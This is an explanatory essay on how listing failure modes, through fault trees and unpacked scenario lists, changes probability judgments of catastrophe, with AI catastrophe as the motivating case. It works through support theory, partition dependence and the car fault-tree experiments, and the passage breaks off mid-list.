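# Listing Failure Modes to Correct Underestimates of Catastrophic Risk

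## What it means to list failure modes

A failure mode is a specific way a system, a plan or a society could come to harm. Engineers list failure modes when an accident is too rare for them to estimate its probability from past cases, and some forecasters now do the same for catastrophes that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. They write down the ways the harm could happen, judge how likely each one is, and combine these judgments into a total probability. In the full method, called probabilistic risk assessment, engineers calculate the chance of an accident from listed sequences of failures, as the US government's Reactor Safety Study did for core melts in 1975.

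One reason to list failure modes is that people may underestimate the probability of catastrophe without a list. Someone who estimates it off the top of their head may never think of some causes, so those causes add nothing to the estimate. They may consider others only as part of a catch-all category, "all other causes", and it is easy to give that category one or two per cent without further thought.

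Formal lists can also leave out failure modes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that critics of reactor risk assessments worried about missing pathways (chains of events that end in an accident), because each omission makes the calculated risk too small. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this problem completeness uncertainty. Its draft guidance separated phenomena that nobody has recognised from factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method of handling. A revised edition puts completeness beside uncertainty about a model's parameters and the model itself, and recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action as part of the response. That recommendation seems sensible, since a longer list helps only with causes that somebody can think of when asked.

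### Trees and scenario lists

The simplest format is a list of scenarios. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The paper also extends the definition to deal with completeness.

A fault tree adds logic to the list. It is a diagram that breaks one unwanted event, the top event, into the causes that could produce it. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US nuclear regulator, suggest top events that range from the loss of a submerged submarine to a car that does not start. Two basic kinds of junction connect the levels of the tree. Under an OR-gate, the upper event happens if at least one of the lower events happens. Under an AND-gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower events happen. The handbook's example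 of an AND-gate is a site that loses its onsite direct-current power when two diesel generators and a battery all fail. Here is a small tree around that example, with invented probabilities for one year:

- **Control room loses power** (OR)
  - All onsite sources fail (AND)
    - Generator 1 fails: 0.1
    - Generator 2 fails: 0.1
    - Battery fails: 0.05
  - Distribution panel burns out: 0.001

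If the three sources fail independently, the AND-gate gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Adding the panel's failure probability brings the total to about 0.0015. Now suppose both generators and the battery are in the same basement, which floods with probability 0.002 a year. A flood disables all three at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The true total is then about 0.0035, so the original tree captured less than half of the risk even though every number in it was right.

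Vesely and colleagues write that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" because the analyst includes only the most credible ones. In their notation, a diamond marks a known fault that the analyst leaves undeveloped, either because it matters too little or because the information is missing. If nobody thought of the flood in the basement, it would not appear in the tree at all.

According to the handbook, the inputs to an OR-gate restate the output with a more specific cause, rather than causing it. For example, "valve closed due to human error" is one way for "valve closed" to be true. Psychologists study the same move as "unpacking", which means replacing a general description of an event (the packed description) with a list of specific cases, with or without a catch-all. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives the example of "homicide"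 and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, so a consistent judge would give them the same probability.

A list can grow without covering any more risk. The handbook distinguishes a system's external boundary, which determines how comprehensive the analysis is, from its limit of resolution, which determines how detailed it is. Extending the boundary to include the basement adds a new source of failure, whereas splitting "generator 1 fails" into fuel, starter and cooling problems only makes the list longer. The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to its completeness, meaning the share of the true probability of failure that the listed causes account for. In the tree above, that share was 0.0015 out of 0.0035, or 43 per cent.

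### The arithmetic of OR and AND

Once each cause has a probability, it is tempting to add them up. Adding is correct only when the causes exclude one another, so that no two can happen together. The general rule for two events subtracts the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Vesely and colleagues use a die to show that adding the probabilities of overlapping events overstates the chance that at least one occurs. The chance of a two is 1/6 and the chance of an even number is 1/2, for a sum of 2/3. But every two is an even number, so the chance of "a two or an even number" is 1/2.

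For causes that are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another, the easiest route goes through the chance that nothing happens. A cause with probability p₁ fails to occur with probability 1 − p₁. Multiplying these figures for all n causes gives the probability that none occurs, and what remains is the probability of at least one:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

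Engineers often add the probabilities of rare events without subtracting the overlaps, since the overlaps are tiny. According to the handbook, this shortcut always overstates the total, by about ten per cent or less when each probability is below 0.1. The ten per cent limit holds for two independent causes at 0.09 each, where the sum is 0.18 and the exact figure is about 0.17, but not for long lists. Ten such causes add up to 0.90, while the exact figure is about 0.61. Adding ten pathways to a social catastrophe at several per cent each therefore inflates the total, even without any psychological effects.

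Independence is a strong assumption. If the ten causes always occurred together because one underlying condition produced them all, the chance of at least one would be 0.09. If no two could occur together, it would be 0.90. The ten separate judgments are compatible with any total in that range, so the estimator also has to judge how the causes are related before calculating one.

An AND-gate multiplies probabilities using P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where P(B given A) is the probability of B once A has happened. If the events are independent, this is P(A) × P(B). When one failure makes another more likely, the AND-gate's output is higher than that product, and the OR-gate's output is lower than it would be for independent causes. Adding a cause under an OR-gate cannot lower the true probability of the event above it, whereas adding a required step to a pathway cannot raise the pathway's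 probability, even if the step makes the story more vivid.

### True probabilities and judged ones

People arguing about lists tend to confuse the true probability of the causes missing from the list, the probability a judge assigns to the catch-all, and the judge's total. To separate these in a hypothetical example, suppose a judge works first with a short list of causes and then with a longer one. The causes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added.

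| | Short list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Judged probability of the named causes | 4% | 7% |
| Weight given to the catch-all | 1% | 1% |
| Judged total | 5% | 8% |
| True probability of unlisted causes, if the true total is 10% | 6% | 3% |
| True probability of unlisted causes, if the true total is 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

If the true total is 10%, the judge's catch-all was far too small at the start, and the longer list brought the total closer to the truth. If the true total is 5%, the judge was exactly right at the start. The judge then gave the new causes three percentage points between them when they deserved half a point, which made the total too high. The judge's answers are the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the upper half of the table which case is true.

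Listing failure modes doesn't change the true total risk unless people act on the list and repair something. It changes which causes fall under the catch-all, and therefore how much probability the catch-all should get. A judge who keeps the catch-all at 1% whatever the list contains, like the one in the table, is almost certainly not tracking the unlisted causes. This is a problem with how the judge divides probability between listed and unlisted causes, and it doesn't show whether the total is too high or too low.

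### Dividing failures and estimating their chance

Experimenters have asked people about failure in two ways. One is to have them divide failures that have already happened among causes. Slovic and colleagues print the instructions for one such task, from the experiment on cars that fail to start in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). For every 100 trips delayed by a starting failure, participants estimated how many delays came from each factor in a diagram, including a final category called "All Other Problems". Their answers had to sum to 100. People who saw a shortened diagram assigned too little of the missing causes' share to that category.

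The other way is to ask how likely the car is to fail to start. No fixed sum constrains that answer. Two drivers could both assign 10 of every 100 failures to "All Other Problems" even if one thinks that one start in 50 fails and the other thinks that one in 5,000 does. In the dividing task, any share taken from the catch-all goes to the named causes, so neglecting the catch-all distorts the division but doesn't change the total.

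Whether the distortion affects the total depends on how the judge estimates it. A mechanic with good records knows how often cars fail to start, and a mistake about the causes doesn't change that figure. A judge without records may have to estimate the total from the causes. Suppose this judge puts the listed causes at 3%, believes they account for 90% of failures, and scales up to a total of 3.3%. If the listed causes really account for only half of failures, the total should have been 6%, so neglecting the catch-all made the estimate too low. Unprecedented catastrophes seem closer to this second case, though a judge can also start from a general impression of danger and never consider the causes.

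So a result on the dividing task does not show how people's estimates of the total change, which must be measured separately. Slovic and colleagues mention a second study in which people who had seen the shortened trees also judged starting failure as a whole to be less likely. This connects the tasks for cars, but it does not show which group better estimated how often cars fail to start.

### Coherence and accuracy

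People's probability judgments are often incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability. One rule is that "A or B" must be at least as likely as A alone, but Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly violated it. Participants seemed to average the likelihoods of the two events. Someone who does this will give a lower estimate when an unlikely cause is added to a likely one, so listing more failure modes could reduce their estimate of the risk.

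The form of incoherence most relevant to lists is subadditivity, which means judging the whole less probable than the sum of the probabilities given to its parts. The reverse is superadditivity. Koehler and colleagues told 115 Stanford students and staff that certain college students each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and asked separately for the probability of each major. Since one of the four had to be correct, the probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but only 7 of the 115 participants gave totals of 100 per cent or less. The error here was therefore in the separate judgments, which were collectively too high.

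The probabilities of a catastrophe's specific cases don't have to add up to a known total. Suppose a judge gives 5% to the packed description and later gives probabilities to its specific cases that add up to 12%, after subtracting overlaps. At least one of those answers is wrong. Perhaps the judge overlooked causes the first time, and 12% is nearer the truth. Perhaps naming each specific case made it seem more likely than it was, as seems to have happened with the college majors. Both answers might also be wrong, with the true figure at 8% or 30%. The judge can restore coherence by raising the first answer or lowering the second, but coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Someone who gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day in a desert is coherent but inaccurate.

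Another reason to be careful about treating the higher estimate as the better one is that whether a list raises or lowers an estimate depends partly on which outcome it covers. Tversky and Koehler (1994) report in *Support Theory* that unpacking an event raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it. Listing ways for a disaster to happen should therefore raise the estimate of its probability, and listing ways to avert it should lower that estimate.

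### The claims to test

The proposal to correct underestimates by listing failure modes depends on three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The most basic claim is that listing failure modes raises the overall probability people assign to a catastrophe. An experimenter can test this by comparing people who judge the catastrophe from a packed description, which doesn't list the failure modes, with people who judge it after seeing or writing a list. Evidence that people neglect the catch-all category when they divide up past failures is only suggestive, because that is a different task.

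Calling the rise a correction is a stronger claim. In the dispute over nuclear power, Slovic and colleagues saw that a rise could be either a correction or mere alarm. Experts' figures would be too low if they failed to imagine some of the ways a reactor could go wrong. But Slovic and colleagues also describe an engineer who defends a nuclear waste site by going through the improbable ways radioactivity could escape, and whose listeners might think, "I didn't realize there were that many things that could go wrong." The audience's estimate rises even though the engineer listed every item to show how small the risk was. To tell a correction from alarm, researchers need outcomes they can use to score both estimates, or at least a record of which failures the original lists missed.

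Even if listing failure modes improves risk estimates for machines with known parts, it may not do so for AI. Cars have failed to start millions of times, and reactors have an operating record. An AI catastrophe on the scale that worries forecasters has no such record, its possible causes overlap, and each pathway may need several uncertain steps. A list could therefore mislead forecasters, either because it misses most of the danger or because they assign too much probability to the items on it.

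## Theories of why a list changes a probability

Whether a list of failure modes corrects a forecaster's estimate or merely causes alarm depends partly on why the estimate rises. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for the rise, some of which would make certain lists lower the estimate instead.

### Support theory

The best-known explanation comes from *Support Theory*, in which Tversky and Koehler propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is a number for how strong the evidence for it seems to the judge. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

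P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Support can come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how closely a student resembles the stereotype of an engineer.

The theory's other assumption concerns unpacking. If A₁ and A₂ are separate cases that together cover everything in A, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

People tend to find more support for "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" than for "homicide". Judging the two cases separately and adding their supports tends to give an even higher total.

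Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a support of 1 and no catastrophe a support of 19. The judged probability of catastrophe is 1/20, or 5%. If a list of failure modes raises the support for catastrophe to 1.8, the estimate becomes 1.8/20.8, or 8.7%. If the forecaster also reads a list of ways to stay safe, and this raises the support for no catastrophe to 30, the estimate drops to 1.8/31.8, or 5.7%. Reading only the safety list would have lowered the estimate from 5% to 1/31, or 3.2%.

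The forecaster could also judge each failure mode separately and add up the answers, as people do when they build an estimate from a fault tree. If five failure modes each have a support of 0.6 against 19.4 for "this doesn't happen", each gets 0.6/20, or 3%, and the sum is 15%. The same forecaster can therefore give 5%, 8.7% or 15% depending on how the question is asked. Expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem, since Koehler and colleagues cite studies in which the separate judgments of physicians and options traders added up to more than 100%.

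Support theory also explains why people neglect the catch-all. "All other causes" is a packed description, so its contents get less support than they would if named. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, model this by multiplying the support of each unnamed cause by a weight, which they interpret as how much the judge attends to that cause while judging the whole category. Suppose three unlisted causes would have supports of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if named, and their weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the last because the judge never thought of that cause. The catch-all then has a support of 0.36 instead of 1.

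Koehler and colleagues propose that people think less carefully about the alternatives to an item when the evidence for that item is stronger. Their model multiplies the alternatives' support by a weight of 1 − b × s(A), where s(A) is the support for the item being judged and b is a positive constant. Suppose exactly one of four possibilities is true, each has a support of 1, and b is 0.1. The three alternatives to any one of them have a combined support of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so each possibility gets 1/3.7, or 27%, and the four add up to 108%. If new evidence triples every support, favouring none of the four over the others, the weight falls to 0.7 and each estimate rises to 3/9.3, or 32%, for a total of 129%.

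In a study by Koehler and colleagues about a murder with five suspects, the probabilities of guilt that people gave added up to a higher total when the story incriminated every suspect more strongly. A report that describes each route to catastrophe in persuasive detail could have the same effect on readers who judge the routes one at a time.

The formula also implies that the probability of catastrophe and the probability of no catastrophe should always add up to 100%, because the same two supports appear in both judgments. This prediction has held up less well. Studies often find that such pairs do add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some that added up to more and some that added up to less. Asking forecasters for the chance that all goes well and subtracting it from 100% may therefore give a different figure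 from asking about catastrophe directly.

### Reminding and highlighting

Koehler and colleagues suggest two reasons why unpacking adds support. A list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and it may make possibilities they already had in mind more prominent. Both effects increase s(A), so the formula does not distinguish them, but only reminding gives the judge information.

Suppose a forecaster remembers four causes of a catastrophe and estimates its probability at 5%. A colleague then shows them a list of six causes, including those four. The two new causes deserve 1% each and don't overlap with the others, so the estimate should rise to 7%. If it rises to 8.7%, highlighting could explain the other 1.7 percentage points. The forecaster had already counted the four familiar causes, and seeing them in print is no evidence that they are more likely.

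If a list changes a forecaster's estimate only by reminding them of failure modes they had forgotten, then a forecaster who wrote the list years ago and knows every item by heart should not change their estimate when they see it again. If they do, reminding can't be the reason, unless they had forgotten some of the items.

Even when a list works by reminding forecasters of causes they forgot, it improves the estimate only if they built the original figure from the causes they remembered, rather than from a record of how often the event happens, and if they give the new causes roughly the right weight. They may also have forgotten safeguards. A list of failure modes corrects only the omissions that made the estimate too low, so a forecaster whose forgotten dangers and safeguards balanced out could be more accurate before reading it. This seems a real worry for AI catastrophe, where people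 can forget both ways to lose control of a system and ways to notice and stop it.

### Reading a description through its typical cases

Support theory as stated above doesn't allow a list of failure modes to lower the judged probability of catastrophe. A rival explanation, which does allow this, is that people interpret a general description narrowly, thinking of its most typical cases and judging those.

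Part of the experiment on college majors by Koehler and colleagues fits this idea. They asked 46 students to rate from 0 to 10 how closely a course in French literature was related to several subjects. The average ratings were 1.72 for economics, 2.76 for psychology, 3.22 for political science and 3.50 for sociology. The average rating for "the social sciences as a whole" was 3.36, much closer to the rating for sociology than to the four subjects' average of 2.80. Koehler and colleagues suggest that the students may have thought of the one social science that fitted best.

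If people do the same with "AI catastrophe", a list can change their estimate in either direction. Suppose a forecaster takes the phrase to mean an AI system escaping human control, and gives that 4%. They would also give 2% to a pandemic that terrorists start with the help of AI, but they didn't realize it counted. A list that includes such a pandemic raises their estimate to 6%. The forecaster's opinion about the world hasn't changed, but they are now answering the question the researcher meant to ask.

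If a list names only unusual cases, followed by "or any other AI catastrophe", the forecaster may concentrate on those cases and give less thought to the scenario they would have pictured on their own. Sloman and colleagues explained falls in judged probability by this shift of attention from typical to atypical examples. The experiments on this effect are relevant to catastrophe lists because a thorough list consists mostly of unusual cases.

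### Sampling hypotheses

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, offer a more mechanical explanation that also covers both increases and decreases in probability. They assume that people can't consider every possibility and instead sample a few, each of which influences what they think of next.

Their computer model holds one hypothesis at a time and generates a possible replacement, usually a similar one. If the replacement is more probable, the model moves to it. If it is less probable, the model moves with a probability equal to the replacement's probability divided by the current hypothesis's. For example, the model would always move to a 2% replacement from a 1% hypothesis, but only a fifth of the time from a 10% hypothesis. The model's estimate for a category is the share of its steps spent on hypotheses in that category.

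A list determines where the sampling of hypotheses starts. Dasgupta and colleagues made up a medical example with four gastrointestinal and four respiratory diseases, which a patient could have in any of 256 combinations. They used their model to estimate the probability that a gastrointestinal disease had caused a patient's fever, nausea and fatigue. The packed question named no specific diseases. Another version named two likely causes, food poisoning and stomach flu, and added "any other gastrointestinal disease". The estimate was higher than for the packed question because sampling started on probable hypotheses and seldom left them. A third version named gastroenteritis and stomach cancer, which were less likely causes. Almost any other hypothesis was more probable, so sampling moved away from these, often to respiratory diseases, and the estimate was lower than for the packed question.

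Both effects faded as the model took more samples, because the starting point mattered less. There is some evidence of this in people. Dasgupta and colleagues cite experiments by Dougherty and Hunter in which subadditivity decreased when participants had more time to answer, but their own experiments only partly confirmed the model's predictions about time pressure and mental load.

The model also reproduces two earlier findings that matter for anyone who wants to use lists:

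- People give a set of hypotheses a lower probability when they came up with it themselves than when somebody hands them the same set. In the model, a judge who has to search for hypotheses comes across alternatives on the way, while a judge who starts from a ready-made list may get stuck on it. Forecasters who write their own failure modes might therefore end up with lower totals than forecasters who read them.
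- Listing implausible alternatives can make an outcome seem more likely. A list of feeble reasons why an AI catastrophe might not happen could then increase the estimate of catastrophe. Support theory predicts the opposite, since any unpacking of safety should add to its support.

With unlimited samples, the model gives the same answer to the packed and unpacked questions, and that answer is correct given what the judge knows. This suggests comparing forecasters with and without a list after long reflection. If their estimates converge, the shared estimate is a better guide to their considered opinion than either group's first answer. It could still be wrong if their information is bad, because more thinking doesn't correct that.

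### The number of categories

A list may also affect people's judgments just through the number of categories it contains. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people who have to divide probability among n categories start by giving each one 1/n, then adjust too little for what they know about the categories. Their judged probabilities therefore depend partly on how many categories there are, an effect called partition dependence.

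A person who divides probability equally among the listed categories, and doesn't adjust from there, can reach extreme estimates. With two categories, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", they give catastrophe 50%. With ten kinds of catastrophe and one category for everything going well, they give catastrophe 10/11, or 91%.

Most people know enough to move away from that. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe judgments as a blend of the support for an event and an equal share for each category. Suppose a forecaster's knowledge points to 2% for catastrophe, and the blend gives knowledge a weight of 90% and equal shares a weight of 10%. The judged totals are then:

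| Categories offered | Judged total for catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 1/2 = 6.8% |
| Ten kinds of catastrophe; no catastrophe | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10/11 = 10.9% |
| Ten kinds of catastrophe; ten ways to stay safe | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10/20 = 6.8% |

With these weights, dividing catastrophe into more kinds would raise the total further, but never above 11.8%, because the equal shares can contribute at most ten percentage points. Dividing the safe outcomes as finely as the catastrophic ones brings the total back to 6.8%, which is still more than three times the probability that the forecaster's knowledge supports.

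Fox and Clemen found partition dependence in five studies, for separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. Fox and Clemen connect it to the car experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues, in which people neglected the catch-all category of a shortened fault tree. They argue that forgetting unlisted causes can't fully explain partition dependence, and neither can confusion about what the categories mean or guesses about what the experimenter wants.

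The wording of a question alone can sometimes suggest the categories. People may start from 1/2 if they compare "Sunday will be the hottest day of the week" with its negation, but from 1/7 if they compare Sunday with each of the other six days. Ding and Feldman (2025) tested such effects on 603 Americans online in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. They describe the replication of the original 2003 studies as mostly successful, with weaker effects. So the number of categories probably matters, but perhaps less than the early experiments implied.

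Knowledge weakens people's tendency to give each item on a list an equal share of the probability, so this tendency should be strongest where people know least. Forecasters have no record of AI catastrophes to adjust towards, so the number of items on their list could affect their estimates a good deal.

### Random error

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) show that a list can inflate the total even if the judge follows the rules of probability and overlooks nothing. In their simplified model, the judge estimates an event's probability by going through remembered episodes and counting the ones in which it happened. The judge misreads each episode with a small probability d, either counting an event that didn't happen or missing one that did.

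Let p be the share of episodes in which the event really happened. The judge correctly counts a fraction 1 − d of those, and wrongly counts a fraction d of the rest. The expected judgment is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

Suppose d is 0.05 and the judge remembers 1,000 episodes, 20 of which contain a catastrophe. The judge counts 19 of the 20 and misreads 49 of the other 980 as catastrophes. The judge therefore counts 68 catastrophes and estimates the probability as 6.8% instead of 2%.

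The same catastrophe can be divided into ten pathways that never occur together, each with a probability of 0.2%. For each pathway, the judge correctly counts 1.9 of the 2 true cases on average and wrongly counts 49.9 others, which gives about 5.2%. The ten judgments add up to about 52%, although the true total is still 2%. In general, the judgments for n separate parts add up to (n − 1)d more than the judgment of the whole, which here is 9 × 0.05, or 45 percentage points.

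Rare events are the worst case because nearly all the episodes are ones in which the event didn't happen. There are many chances to count the event by mistake and few chances to miss it. With d at 0.05, the judgments look like this:

| True probability | Expected judgment | Judgment divided by truth |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 1.03 |
| 10% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 2% | 6.8% | 3.4 |
| 0.2% | 5.2% | 26 |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | about 500 |

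The expected judgment is correct for an event with a probability of 50% and too low for more likely events. For the least likely events in the table, the expected judgment barely depends on the true probability. A pathway at 0.2% is twenty times as likely as one at 0.01%, but their expected judgments differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The formula also explains why the probabilities people give to two complementary events tend to add up to 100%, because the error raises one by the same amount as it lowers the other. Costello and Watts consider this an advantage of their theory, because they see the same result in support theory as an extra assumption.

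Their main evidence comes from combinations of judgments in which the errors should cancel. They asked 83 people about the weather in Ireland, including the chance that a random day would be cloudy, cold, "cloudy and cold" or "cloudy or cold". For any two events, the probability of A plus the probability of B, minus the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B", should equal zero. In the participants' answers, this sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, even though 49% of the "A and B" judgments were higher than the judgment of A or of B alone, which is impossible for true probabilities.

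In another experiment with 66 people, Costello and Watts also looked at combinations in which one or two units of error should be left over. The averages were about 25 points for one unit and 51 for two, as the model predicts. The combinations in which the error should cancel fit the model less well than their pooled average of −0.01 suggests, because one averaged −3.9 and another 3.8.

Those leftovers imply that d is about 0.25, five times the value in the illustration. With d at 0.25, the packed catastrophe would get 26% and the ten pathways would add up to 251%. People don't give answers like that about asteroid strikes, so the model can't apply to very rare events in the same form as it does to Irish weather. People remember plenty of cloudy days but have no episodes of an unprecedented catastrophe to count. Costello and Watts regard misread memories as only one possible source of error.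 They also expect people to check their answers consciously now and then, and someone who did so would surely notice pathways that added up to 251%.

A related theory attributes the effect to caution instead of misreadings. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) describes a judge who imagines N cases and then moves the answer towards 50%, because a few imagined cases are weak grounds for answering 0% or 100%. The formula is the same as in the noise account, except that d becomes α/(N + 2α), where α is a constant that affects the size of the adjustment. If α is 1, d is 0.05 for a judge who imagines 18 cases and 0.25 for one who imagines two. Answering 5% instead of 0% after imagining 18 safe futures is reasonable for a single question about which the judge knows little, but it is unreasonable to do this for each of ten pathways and add up the answers.

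In the noise account, however, the excess comes entirely from adding separate estimates. The judge treats "pathway 1 or pathway 2 or … pathway 10" as an event like any other, with one chance of error per episode. A forecaster who reads all ten pathways and then gives a single figure should therefore still answer 6.8% on average. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that this account can't explain why a list would ever lower an estimate.

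### A long list of improbable catastrophes

Suppose forecasters read a list of twenty ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Each has a true probability of 0.1%, and no two can happen together. The theories disagree about how reading the list would affect the forecasters' estimates, and about whether any increase would make those estimates more accurate.

| Theory | Predicted effect of the list | When a rise is a correction |
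|---|---|---|
| Support theory, through reminding | The total rises with each overlooked cause | When the original estimate left those causes out and the forecaster weighs them properly |
| Support theory, through highlighting | The total rises even if the forecaster knew every item | Only if the original estimate happened to be too low |
| Narrow interpretation | The total rises if the list widens the meaning of "catastrophe", and falls if odd items displace typical ones | When the forecaster had taken the question too narrowly |
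| Sampling | The total falls at first, because the items are improbable, and the effect fades with thought | When longer thought without the list would also have led to the higher figure |
| Equal shares | The total rises towards a ceiling, unless somebody divides the safe outcomes as finely | Only if the original estimate happened to be too low |
| Random error | A single estimate stays the same, but separate estimates add up to far too much | Never in this example, since even the packed estimate is too high |

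The last two rows give very different totals. With the same weights as before, equal shares would bring the total to 11.3%. Random error with d = 0.05 would make the twenty separate estimates add up to 102%, even though the true total is 2%.

Printing a small probability beside each item could also lower people's estimate of the total. Research on the "unlikelihood effect" finds that people sometimes judge an outcome less likely after they learn the several pathways to it and the probability of each. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024) reports six experiments in which a small share of participants, who gave very low answers, accounted for at least part of the effect. Some participants didn't realise what the total was, and helping them understand the figures reduced the effect.

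More than one of these mechanisms could affect the same forecaster, so a higher estimate after seeing a list is weak evidence that the forecaster had overlooked something. An experimenter could learn more by showing one group a list with an added cause that most people forget, and another group a list with a familiar cause split in two, such as "cyberattack" divided into attacks on power grids and attacks on banks. If reminding explains the rise, the forgotten cause should raise the total probability and the split should do little, at least among people who already had both kinds of attack in mind. If the split raises the total just as much, the forecasters are probably responding to the length of the list.

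## Experiments on the share given to unlisted causes

A 1978 experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues comes close to that comparison. They deleted whole branches from a fault tree for a car that fails to start, and in other versions they split one branch into two. In the main task, people divided failures among the causes, which measures the catch-all's share of the failures. In the second study mentioned earlier, people also judged the chance that a car fails to start at all, and those who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates than those who saw the full one.

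### A car that fails to start

The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". According to Slovic and colleagues, who reprint the results, 93 college students saw it. Another 29 students saw a short tree without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 26 saw one without the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. Each student divided 100 delays of at least a minute among the branches on the sheet. The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first short tree.

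The table gives the average share of failures, in per cent, that each group assigned to each branch.

| | Students, full tree | Students, first short tree | Students, second short tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, first short tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
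| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| What "all other problems" should have received | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |

The last row comes from adding up answers to the full tree. Students who saw that tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems, for a total of 46.8%. Students who saw the first short tree could only put those same failures under "all other problems", so they should have given that category about 46.8%, but they gave it 14%.

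Deleting the three branches freed 39 percentage points, but only 6.2 of them (16%) went to the catch-all. The figure was 28% with the second short tree and 41% among the mechanics. The rest went to the remaining branches. With the first short tree, the shares for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems each grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, much as if the students had ignored the missing branches and scaled up what was left. This happened even though their instructions included a warning that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

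Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to the catch-all, while students with the same tree moved 16%. But groups of 13 and 16 people are too small to show how much the mechanics' experience helped.

The figures in the last row come from people's guesses, not from counts of real breakdowns. The mechanics blamed the battery for 41% of failures, while the students blamed it for 26%. The experiment shows that people give a set of causes less weight when nobody names them. Finding out whether the full tree or the short one produced better estimates would require comparing both with repair records.

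### Extra detail and extra branches

People can lengthen a list by spelling out what each heading covers or by adding headings. In the car study, Fischhoff and colleagues found only small effects when they added detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches. Apparently people could already estimate from a branch's name alone how troublesome it would look with its contents written out.

Splitting a branch had a larger effect. In one version, the researchers divided the ignition system into an "ignition system" and a "distribution system", each with some of the original problems. Slovic and colleagues report that people attributed about 30% more failures to a given set of problems when it appeared as two branches than when it appeared as one. At that rate, a branch with 14% of the failures would get about 18% after the split, and the other branches would lose about four percentage points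 in total, even though people had received no new information about cars. Support theory can accommodate both results because it allows judging the parts separately to add more support than describing the whole more fully.

The splitting effect also casts some doubt on the standard that Fischhoff and colleagues used for the catch-all. People with the full tree gave four separate figures for the causes that people with a short tree had to cover with one. If people give causes more weight when they are listed separately, the target of 46.8% was too high. Dividing it by 1.3, the factor found for splitting, leaves 36%, which is still more than twice the students' 14%. Splitting one line into four may inflate the share by more than splitting it into two, but inflation would have to account for 70% of the target for the students' figure to look right, and about half for the mechanics' figure to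 look right.

Partition dependence, the pull towards giving each category an equal share, can explain only part of the neglect. Someone who ignored what the branches contained would give the four relevant categories 4/7 of the failures (57%) on the full tree and the catch-all 1/4 (25%) on the short tree. This 32-point drop is very close to the 33 points that the catch-all lost among students with the first short tree.

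But the students also considered what the branches contained. On the full tree they gave mischief 5.1%, when an equal share would have been 14.3%. If their answers were a blend of knowledge and equal shares, the equal shares had a weight of at most 36%, since a larger weight would have pushed mischief above 5.1% even if the students believed that it never happened. If the weight was the same for both trees, equal shares explain at most 11 or 12 points of the drop, and something else must explain the remaining 21 or so.

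### Forgetting, ambiguity and trust

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the neglect:

- Availability: people judge by the causes that come to mind, and causes missing from the page come to mind less easily.
- Ambiguity: some causes fit more than one branch. A driver who thinks of a corroded cable between the battery and the starter might file it under "battery" when the tree has no branch for the starting system.
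- Credibility: people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, and conclude that the remaining causes must be minor.

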